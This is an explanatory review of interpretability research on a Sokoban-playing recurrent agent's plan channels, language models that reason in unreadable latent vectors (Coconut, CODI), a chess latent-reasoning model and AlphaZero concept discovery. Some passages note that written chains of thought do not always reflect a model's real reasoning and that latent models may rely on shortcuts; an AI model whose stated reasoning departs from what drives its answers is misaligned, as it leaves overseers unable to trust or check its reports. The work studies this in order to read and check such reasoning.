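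The agent's route was easy to change in one study and hard to change in the other. The 2025 paper suggests this is because the agent's planned path affects its moves only when it is not pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent walked a long way before it reached any box, but in the standard levels it was already pushing one during many of its moves. The same information can therefore affect some moves and not others, and an average over all moves hides this.

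### Pacing

The agent has no action for waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. They argue that training encouraged these loops, even though each step reduces its reward, because they give the network time to finish its plan.

Some of their evidence is only suggestive. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when extra time helps most. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at matched times outside loops. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. But a poor plan has more room to improve, and the researchers matched the steps by time, not by plan quality.

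Their interventions are more convincing. Forcing the network to take six extra computation steps before its first move removed about 75% of early loops. They also replaced each loop with the same number of computation steps on an unchanged board. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, so waiting had nearly the same effect as walking in the loop in those levels.

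The researchers also trained new networks that had a "wait" action and varied the penalty for using it. As this penalty fell below the penalty for moving, the networks waited more and walked in loops less, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant.

It is unclear what in the network's state triggers a loop. A linear probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not represent being in a loop. A failed linear probe is weak evidence for this, and "in a loop" may be the wrong property to look for. The agent may pace whenever no planned path is strong enough to determine its next move, without a separate signal for pacing. A better probe would use the strength of the planned paths to predict when a loop starts. Researchers could then strengthen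 an unfinished path and see whether the agent stops pacing and pushes a box too early.

### Path channels

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many could be read directly, which made the probes largely unnecessary. For example, one channel is strongly active at a square if a box there will later move down.

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 20 |
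| Direction in which the agent will move | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. To test the grouping, they erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference in group size does not fully explain the gap.

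Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will go right and another will later go down. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel stores the later move. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the stored move transfers to the short-term "down" channel.

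The agent's channels copy the boxes' paths, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Four more channels pick out the next move at the agent's position, and another four spread that move across the board for the final network to read.

Editing the channels according to their labels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The best rates with the earlier probes were 82.5% and 20.7%, so the improvement for boxes is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the improvement to the earlier probes giving weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

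### How paths grow and disappear

The kernels between path channels show how the network builds a plan. In a simplified example, a box at square 1 has to reach a target at square 7 of the same row, so the "right" channel must become active at squares 1 to 6.

| Stage | Active squares in the "right" channel |
|---|---|
| The input marks the box and the approach to the target | 1, 6 |
| After one update | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
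| After two updates | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights that extend a path plan-extension kernels. A forward kernel copies activation one square further in the direction of travel, and a backward kernel copies it one square in the opposite direction. The path therefore grows from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from changes in the probes' predictions. Negative contributions at the box and the target keep the path from growing past them. Other kernels produce turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

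The same kernels remove bad paths. If square 4 is a wall, the "right" channel becomes negative there. The backward kernel copies the negative value to square 3, then 2, then 1, cancelling the path and leaving room for another. In one level, a path growing back from the target hit a wall, faded back to an earlier junction and then took a different branch. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this on cases from 512 levels where a path had faded next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where other mechanisms also produce negative values.

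One of those mechanisms selects between competing routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small difference in activation grows until only one direction remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that this preference comes from timing rather than a number in the network's state for path length, because a shorter path usually connects first. To test this, they started the network with two partly built paths, each two squares from completion. The network chose the path of length 13 over the path of length 7.

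Their account also led to a fix for the network, which could solve a zigzag level only up to 15×15 squares because activation faded along longer paths. Multiplying the state-update kernels by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25.

### What the account leaves out

Twenty-one channels have no label, and many of the other channels' labels are only approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear fit to predict each channel's values from the board and the future moves. The predicted and actual values had an average correlation of 66% for box channels and 48% for combined channels, so the labels leave more than half of the variation unexplained. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds because a linear fit misses patterns such as the gradual growth of a path and the traces of rejected routes.

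The clean kernel patterns are averages, and most individual kernels differ from them, often by a shift or an extra square or two. The account also mostly leaves out the cell state, although replacing it with its average at the start of each move reduced performance by 21%.

Some of the agent's behaviour has no explanation yet. The agent may push one box part of the way, switch to another and then return to the first, and the researchers don't explain what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. None of the channel groups corresponds to pacing either. In their notes, the researchers describe one combined channel in which a single square seems to track either elapsed time or expected reward, which would be a natural place to start looking.

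Four other DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels, so the main findings are not specific to one training run. But the automatic method used to label those networks agreed only moderately with the manual labels on the original network (F1 of 73.7%).

Researchers also disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues describe a process resembling search from both ends at once. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best, because they could not find a value attached to each plan. The 2025 paper describes competing partial paths whose activation works somewhat like a value, and by then the definition of search was less clear than the mechanism.

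### Why decomposition worked here

The network is small enough for people to inspect every channel. It has 96 channels to store 16 properties (four directions each for boxes and the agent, over both a short and a long horizon), so there is little pressure towards superposition. The recurrent layers also multiply their values channel by channel, so rotating the channels would change the computation, unlike rotating a transformer's residual stream.

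Sparse autoencoders therefore added little. In the 2024 paper, each interpretable feature they found was already present in an individual channel. When used to predict the agent's moves, the channels had F1 scores averaging 5.9 points higher than those of the autoencoder features.

The board-shaped state also helped, because researchers could tell from each number's position which square it concerned, although they had to correct for shifts of a square or two in many channels. The layout may also help the network. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without it solved only 74% of the easiest levels and did not benefit from extra steps. Looking for a plan in that network would help show how much the interpretation depends on the layout, since the game and the human concepts would be the same.

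Finally, researchers could recognise the network's routes and its search from both ends because they already understood both ideas. They would not have this advantage with a network that uses game concepts people lack.

### How far this carries over to language models

Language models have no board to show where to look for each part of a plan. *Where's the Plan?*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep information about a coming rhyme at the last word of the previous line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, that information seems to move to the line break. A probe at a fixed position could therefore find a plan in one model and miss it in another.

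Predicting future words from a model's state is also not enough to show that the model plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task needs no plan. They count a model as planning only if it has a representation that causes it to produce a later word and to prepare for that word.

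They found this on a small scale in the Qwen-3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant", which make it more likely to write "an" instead of "a". Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold often corrected mistakes. But here the model is planning only one word past the article. When writing rhyming couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead. Planning did improve with size, so models much larger than these may do better. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, another 2026 paper, likewise finds that, in two models, signals about future tokens weaken sharply with distance.

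Finding the weights that build a plan will also be much harder in a language model. The DRC's kernels apply the same rule at every square and mostly move information between neighbouring squares, while attention in a transformer can connect distant positions and changes with the input. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of large language models often hold only for the prompt the researchers studied, whereas an account of the DRC's weights applies to every level.

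## Language models that reason in vectors instead of words

Before answering, most language models that reason step by step write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary words. People can read these steps, but the steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A newer kind of model instead passes a vector, called a latent thought, from one step to the next. Like the Sokoban network's channels, these vectors carry intermediate results forward, but they have no board-shaped layout to show what each number concerns.

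### How Coconut and CODI feed a vector back

An ordinary language model uses its final hidden state to score every word in its vocabulary, picks one word, and takes that word's embedding as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the detour through words. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the hidden state itself becomes the next input:

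h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the transformer, h_t is its final-layer state at the last position, and the e's are the vectors fed back so far. In Coconut, g leaves the state unchanged. After a fixed number of thoughts, often six, the model switches back to words and writes the rest of its response. Unlike the rounds of a looped transformer, each thought has its own position, so later steps can attend to all earlier thoughts. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier, much like a halting gate, to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

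Coconut's training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts, beginning at the front. With two thoughts per step, a three-step problem goes through these stages:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, answer |

The loss covers only the words after the thoughts, so training favors thoughts that help predict the rest of the solution, whether or not they encode the steps they replaced. The gradual schedule matters a lot. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small language model GPT-2 scored 34.1% with the schedule, 14.4% when training started at the last stage, and 16.5% when trained to answer without any reasoning.

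Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoid the stages by training one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out a solution in words. As the student, it answers the same question with six latent thoughts. The loss is

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_match

The first two terms are ordinary prediction losses. The third is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's activations, across all layers, at the colon in "The answer is:". Training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's, not the reverse. CODI's g is a small two-layer network that transforms each state before it is fed back. With CODI, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. Without the third term, it scored 24.5%.

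Neither method specifies what an individual thought should contain.

### A parallel search or a scratchpad

A reasoning step written in words commits the model to one path. Hao and colleagues argue that a latent thought can represent several paths at once, which would allow something like breadth-first search, where all branches advance one level at a time. They built a task, ProsQA, to test this. Each question lists statements about made-up categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must find a chain of statements linking a named individual to the right category.

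To see which paths were open, the researchers interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it could name next. In one example, an individual, Alex, was directly linked to four categories. After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely of the four at 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus", which Alex reaches through "grimpus", had a probability of 0.87. A model that had committed to "lempus" after the first thought could not have reached "rorpus". Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model also judged categories more accurately when they were close to the end of a chain, so it makes sense to postpone the choice until the search nears the end. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

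The other reading is that latent thoughts work as a scratchpad for intermediate results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives a clear example from Coconut, using a problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the latent vectors with the logit lens, which converts a vector into a ranking of words. The top-ranked tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

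Shen and colleagues found that CODI's thoughts often decoded to intermediate results. On problems it answered correctly, the expected intermediate results were among the five top-ranked tokens in 97.1% of cases with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. The numbers used to compute a result were often among the tokens the thought attended to most. Thoughts that held results tended to alternate with thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful.

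The evidence for search, unlike the scratchpad evidence, may reflect work the model did while reading the question. The probabilities come from words it produces after the thought, when it can still attend to the whole question. One of Hao and colleagues' own comparisons also counts against the search interpretation. When they kept the training stages but replaced every fed-back vector with the same learned token, the model still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, though only 24.1% on GSM8K, ten points below Coconut.

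### The same patterns in control models

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, turned this comparison into a systematic test. They trained versions of GPT-2 small on ProsQA and, separately, on GSM8K. Alongside Coconut and CODI, they trained two matched controls:

- The fixed-token model goes through Coconut's stages but receives learned tokens in place of fed-back vectors.
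- The disturbed-curriculum model feeds vectors back as Coconut does, but with probability 0.3 its training takes an example from a different stage.

They also tested ordinary GPT-2 and a version trained on written reasoning.

On the graph task, Coconut showed the reported signs of search, with probability concentrating on the right candidates over successive thoughts. The fixed-token model showed the same pattern without feedback. The pattern reversed in the disturbed-curriculum model, which does have feedback. The signs of search therefore depended more on the training schedule than on the feedback that was supposed to produce them.

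On the arithmetic task, the expected intermediate results were easier to decode from the fixed-token model than from CODI. Coconut, the disturbed-curriculum model and even the model trained only on written reasoning showed some alternation between results and other tokens. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the solution steps much less closely as depth increased, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly scratchpad. Attention was no better as evidence, because ordinary GPT-2 directed much of its attention to thought positions that the researchers had forced into its input, although it had never trained with any.

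These controls show that the patterns are not specific to latent feedback, but the patterns could still be part of a real mechanism. The fixed token is the same for every problem, but the layers above it can attend to the question and compute something different each time, so the fixed-token model could also have a scratchpad. To find out whether any of these models uses one, researchers have to intervene on its internal states.

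### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Disturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

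Coconut can solve the graph task without its thoughts, even though this task inspired the interpretation that its thoughts carry out a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same on ProsQA and on a simpler logic task, with both methods and two base models. The latent models rarely needed any of their thoughts to reach an answer, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47–98% of their steps.

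The disturbed-curriculum model did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, possibly because mixing the stages also gave it practice at writing out solutions, so it could go back to words once the thoughts were removed. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times as large, removing the thoughts slightly lowered the disturbed-curriculum version's score, from 51.7% to 49.4%.

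Coconut's fall to 7.7% when its thoughts are removed probably overstates what they contribute. Hao and colleagues got 16.5% from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, which is well above 7.7%, so removing the thoughts must do some damage beyond the loss of reasoning. By the end of Coconut's training, thoughts always come before the answer, so a prompt without them is unfamiliar.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made a fairer comparison by training single models that could answer directly, with latent thoughts or with written reasoning. On the two logic tasks, latent thoughts and direct answers differed by at most 0.4 points. The differences on arithmetic were also small:

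| Method and base model | Gain on GSM8K from latent thoughts over a direct answer (points) |
|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 |

Written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent reasoning in the same models. A model trained on three modes may learn the latent one less well, so the results could understate how well latent reasoning works. But they suggest that much of its benefit comes from training on worked solutions, which also improves direct answers.

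### Causal tracing and the directions that matter

Thoughts can affect an answer even if the model could manage without them. To measure this, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on one problem and saved its activations, then ran it on a partner problem with a different answer while restoring some of the saved activations. The score is

1 − D_patched / D_partner

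where each D measures how far the model's word probabilities are from those of the original run. If the partner run is 2.0 away and restoring the thoughts brings it to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse.

On the graph task, restoring the question recovered a lot, while restoring the thoughts recovered almost nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than restoring the question in Coconut, CODI and the disturbed-curriculum model. The restored thoughts moved the output back towards the original problem even though the input still contained the partner's question, so they must carry information about the problem that the later computation uses. This happened in the disturbed-curriculum model even though removing the thoughts improved its accuracy, which shows that thoughts can influence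 the output without making it more accurate.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the part of each thought that has this influence. For every problem, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would alter the loss most. They kept just enough directions to account for 95% of the total squared size of these gradients. GPT-2 small's thoughts have 768 dimensions, and the average number of directions was:

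| Model | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 12 | 127 |
| CODI | 33 | 36 |
| Fixed tokens | 16 | 142 |
| Disturbed curriculum | 16 | 122 |

On arithmetic, deleting these directions made every model less accurate, while deleting the same number of random directions barely changed accuracy. Coconut's 127 directions are about a sixth of the space, so "low-dimensional" describes CODI better than Coconut here. CODI's count alternates between 51–64 and 13–18 from one thought to the next. Future work could check whether the thoughts with more directions are the ones where the logit lens can read a result.

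On the graph task, deleting the directions did no harm, but in both Coconut and the fixed-token model, strongly amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree and that these thoughts have a little. The sensitive directions hold only 2.6% of the length of Coconut's thoughts, while 12 random directions would hold about 12% on average, so amplifying the random directions changed the thoughts more but had less effect on the answers. However, the researchers multiplied these components by up to 100, far outside the range the model normally encounters. The result is therefore good evidence that later layers would respond to such a signal, but much weaker evidence that they normally receive one.

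Coconut's thoughts on the graph task also barely changed from step to step. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any fitted model did. A search that advanced one level per thought should produce larger changes, although the small sensitive part of each thought did keep changing.

Knowing which directions matter narrows the search for what they represent, because a probe that reads only these directions would be less likely to pick up information that has no effect on the answer. The gradients alone do not show what each direction represents.

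### Why studies of latent thoughts disagree

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, conclude that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, call Coconut's thoughts uninterpretable placeholders and report that the models rely on shortcuts, such as favouring an answer option that was often correct in training. Yet both groups gave a model the reasoning from a different question, and their results are similar. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

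| Study and model | Latent thoughts exchanged | Written reasoning exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 2.5 | 95.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 17.9 | 52.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 7.8 | 73.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.4 | 62.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Falcon 3 7B | 23.1 | 74.9 |

Chang and colleagues base their optimism on other evidence. They trained a linear map from latent thoughts to the activations of the matching written steps, which raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. However, both sets of vectors come from the same question, so part of the match could reflect the question rather than the step. They also edited an early thought in the direction that made the correct answer more likely. This changed 24.1% of answers, compared with 10.7% when they removed every thought. The model therefore responds to a well-chosen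 edit, but an edit chosen for its effect on the answer reveals little about what the thought contained beforehand.

The argument that thoughts are placeholders also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues swapped thoughts on MMLU exam questions, but they had fine-tuned their models on ProntoQA, the simpler of the two logic tasks on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found thoughts to be unnecessary. Such training does little to teach a model to use its thoughts.

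Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on arithmetic are the best evidence that latent thoughts can be readable. They searched the ten top-ranked tokens at each latent position for a complete solution, treating numbers from the question as already available. They found one for 65–93% of correct answers but only 24–36% of wrong ones. When they searched for solutions taken from other problems, they found them in 2–8% of cases, so the search does not match just any solution.

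Dilgren and Wiegreffe also proposed calculations that the thoughts might hold, without consulting a known solution, and tested them by changing a number in the question. If a thought seemed to hold 10 × 3 = 30, for instance, changing the 3 to a 4 should make it decode to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step of a solution passed all three such tests in 67% of correctly answered problems. This rules out many coincidences and shows that the thoughts track the calculation. It does not show that the answer depends on the thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that it does.

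The task explains part of the disagreement, since thoughts matter little for logic puzzles and more for arithmetic. Training method and base model also matter, and the effect of each depends on the other. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed by no more than 8 for CODI. Similarly, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing on arithmetic and found that, in the larger model, restoring CODI's thoughts still recovered much of the original output, while restoring Coconut's had a negligible effect. Logit-lens readings were less consistent, because CODI's regular alternation between results and filler disappeared in the larger model.

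Some thoughts also have more influence than others. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers both methods on three base models. According to Aswal and colleagues, it finds uneven effects that can reach well beyond the next step. Editing a single thought could therefore give a different result from editing all of them.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why any of their thoughts resemble solution steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning in some other way, such as during pretraining.

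### Latent thoughts in a chess model

The chess experiments in *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) are a useful addition because a program can check whether a move is legal, and because they cover the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to explain and choose chess moves, then replaced part of each explanation with four latent thoughts, as in Coconut. Kshirsagar then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that depended first on whether the move was legal and then on how good it was. The share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%, and the model stopped declaring checkmates that did not exist, but it did not get better at finding the best move.

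Kshirsagar then interfered with the thoughts in five ways. The table gives the percentage of legal moves:

| What the model received | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Its own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of typical length | 48 | 60 |
| No thought positions | 44 | 57 |
| Padding in the thought positions | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros in the thought positions | 1 | 9 |

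(The 58% comes from a second run of the model that had scored 61%.)

Vectors with no information about the board worked as well as the real thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with zeros did hurt performance, which on its own would have suggested that they were essential, but the model never receives a zero vector in normal use. When Kshirsagar repeated the tests on 1,000 board positions after reinforcement learning, removing the thought positions caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance, while average and random vectors still had no detectable effect. The model seems to need vectors of roughly the right size in the thought positions, but not any particular content.

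The thoughts were also nearly identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This similarity alone would be weak evidence, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of their length, and the influential part of Coconut's thoughts on the graph task was much smaller than that. Replacing the thoughts with an average vector is more convincing because it removes every difference between boards, including any that a similarity score would miss.

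Similar results can support opposite conclusions. Kshirsagar describes tests on Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics, in which zeros also lowered accuracy the most and random vectors the least. Switch's developers concluded that its latent steps help it reach its answers, partly because random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. But they tested only problems that the model had solved with latent steps. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and a disturbance that changed a few answers at random could only lower it. Including problems the model had failed would show whether the loss was larger than such random changes would cause.

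Kshirsagar argues that latent reasoning helps mainly by shaping the model's weights during training. This fits the comparison between latent and direct answers in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models, but the chess experiments do not isolate the effect. The model with latent thoughts produced legal moves more often than one trained with reinforcement learning on written explanations (61% against 52%), but each number comes from a single training run, and the two runs differed in length and learning rate. A better control would train a model through the same stages, deleting the written sections without adding latent thoughts in their place, and then apply the same reinforcement learning. If that model also produced about 61% legal moves, the gain would not depend on latent thoughts, even during training.

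## AlphaZero and chess concepts without a human name

The researchers who read plans from the Sokoban network were looking for routes, a concept they already had. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harder case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and plays better than any person, so its strength may come partly from ideas that no player has named.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

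### Looking for concepts that players already have

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. They defined a concept as a function that computes a number from a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from the handwritten evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they added 116 of their own.

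For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers. In an earlier version of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report that from step 64,000 a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The same probes on the raw board and the untrained network served as baselines, so training must have produced the improvement.

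The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts, to see which concepts mattered. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space had a clear weight by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the formula's piece values were close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results and also concluded that it had learned material first and king safety later. Neither analysis involved changing the network's activations, so the findings don't prove that AlphaZero uses these concepts.

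A study like this can find only concepts that somebody has already written down as a function. Several results suggested that the list of concepts was incomplete. Decoding accuracy for most concepts levelled off around the tenth layer, so it is unclear what the other ten layers do. Stockfish's threat score became easier to decode as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. The network may have stopped representing threats as Stockfish does, or it may have begun to encode them nonlinearly. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into parts without using any labels, and they couldn't explain most of the parts in the later layers.

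The probe's errors were one way to find patterns outside the list of concepts. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look a move ahead. But this method worked because any chess player would recognise the pattern.

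### Finding a concept vector from search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues replaced human labels with AlphaZero's own preferences in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first posted in 2023). They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line of play the search chose and another it rated clearly worse.

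They assumed that some concept is more strongly present all along the chosen line, and that it corresponds to a direction v in one layer's activations. They then looked for the v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ after every move t, where z⁺ₜ is the activation on the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation on the rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum favours vectors with few nonzero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin.

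Suppose the layer has three numbers and the margin is 1:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The smallest vector that works is (½, 0, 0). The first number is higher on the chosen line after both moves, while the differences in the other two numbers change sign between the first move and the second.

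The real layers are much larger, with 16,384 numbers each, and a single position provides few comparisons, so a great many vectors will fit. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence. A vector could still fit one position perfectly but be meaningless in all others.

### Testing whether another network can learn the concept

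The first filter was whether a concept could be taught:

1. Find other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one.
2. Choose as a student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same best move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions.
3. Train the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
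4. Test it on prototypes it has not seen.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts Schut and colleagues plot, students trained on prototypes improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

However, training on prototypes also improved the student's performance on random positions more than training on random positions did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the prototypes being generally instructive rather than from the concept they share. The student was also an earlier version of the same network, so its success is only weak evidence that a person could learn the concept.

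### Testing whether the concept is new

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In the last of the main layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. In the layer that outputs moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers took these higher counts for AlphaZero's games as a sign that the two layers might contain concepts that human play lacks.

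They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions of each set of games:

novelty = error with human-game directions − error with AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The score is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people. A concept can pass with an error of 0.30 for human games and 0.29 for AlphaZero's, even though human games capture it almost as well. More importantly, both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the test only compares the positions that arise in the two kinds of game. Grandmasters may understand an idea that seldom appears in their games.

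One surviving concept shows how hard it is to judge novelty. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from a different square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice that exposed White's own king.

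Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but their use in these positions surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also used a graph to link the vector to named concepts, but its links to space and to recapturing pieces don't narrow down its meaning much.

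### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples, so they did not need to describe them. Their four participants were all current or former world champions. Each participant first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

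| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which can't be right, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32, but simpler tests give weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time, and all four people would improve about 6% of the time.

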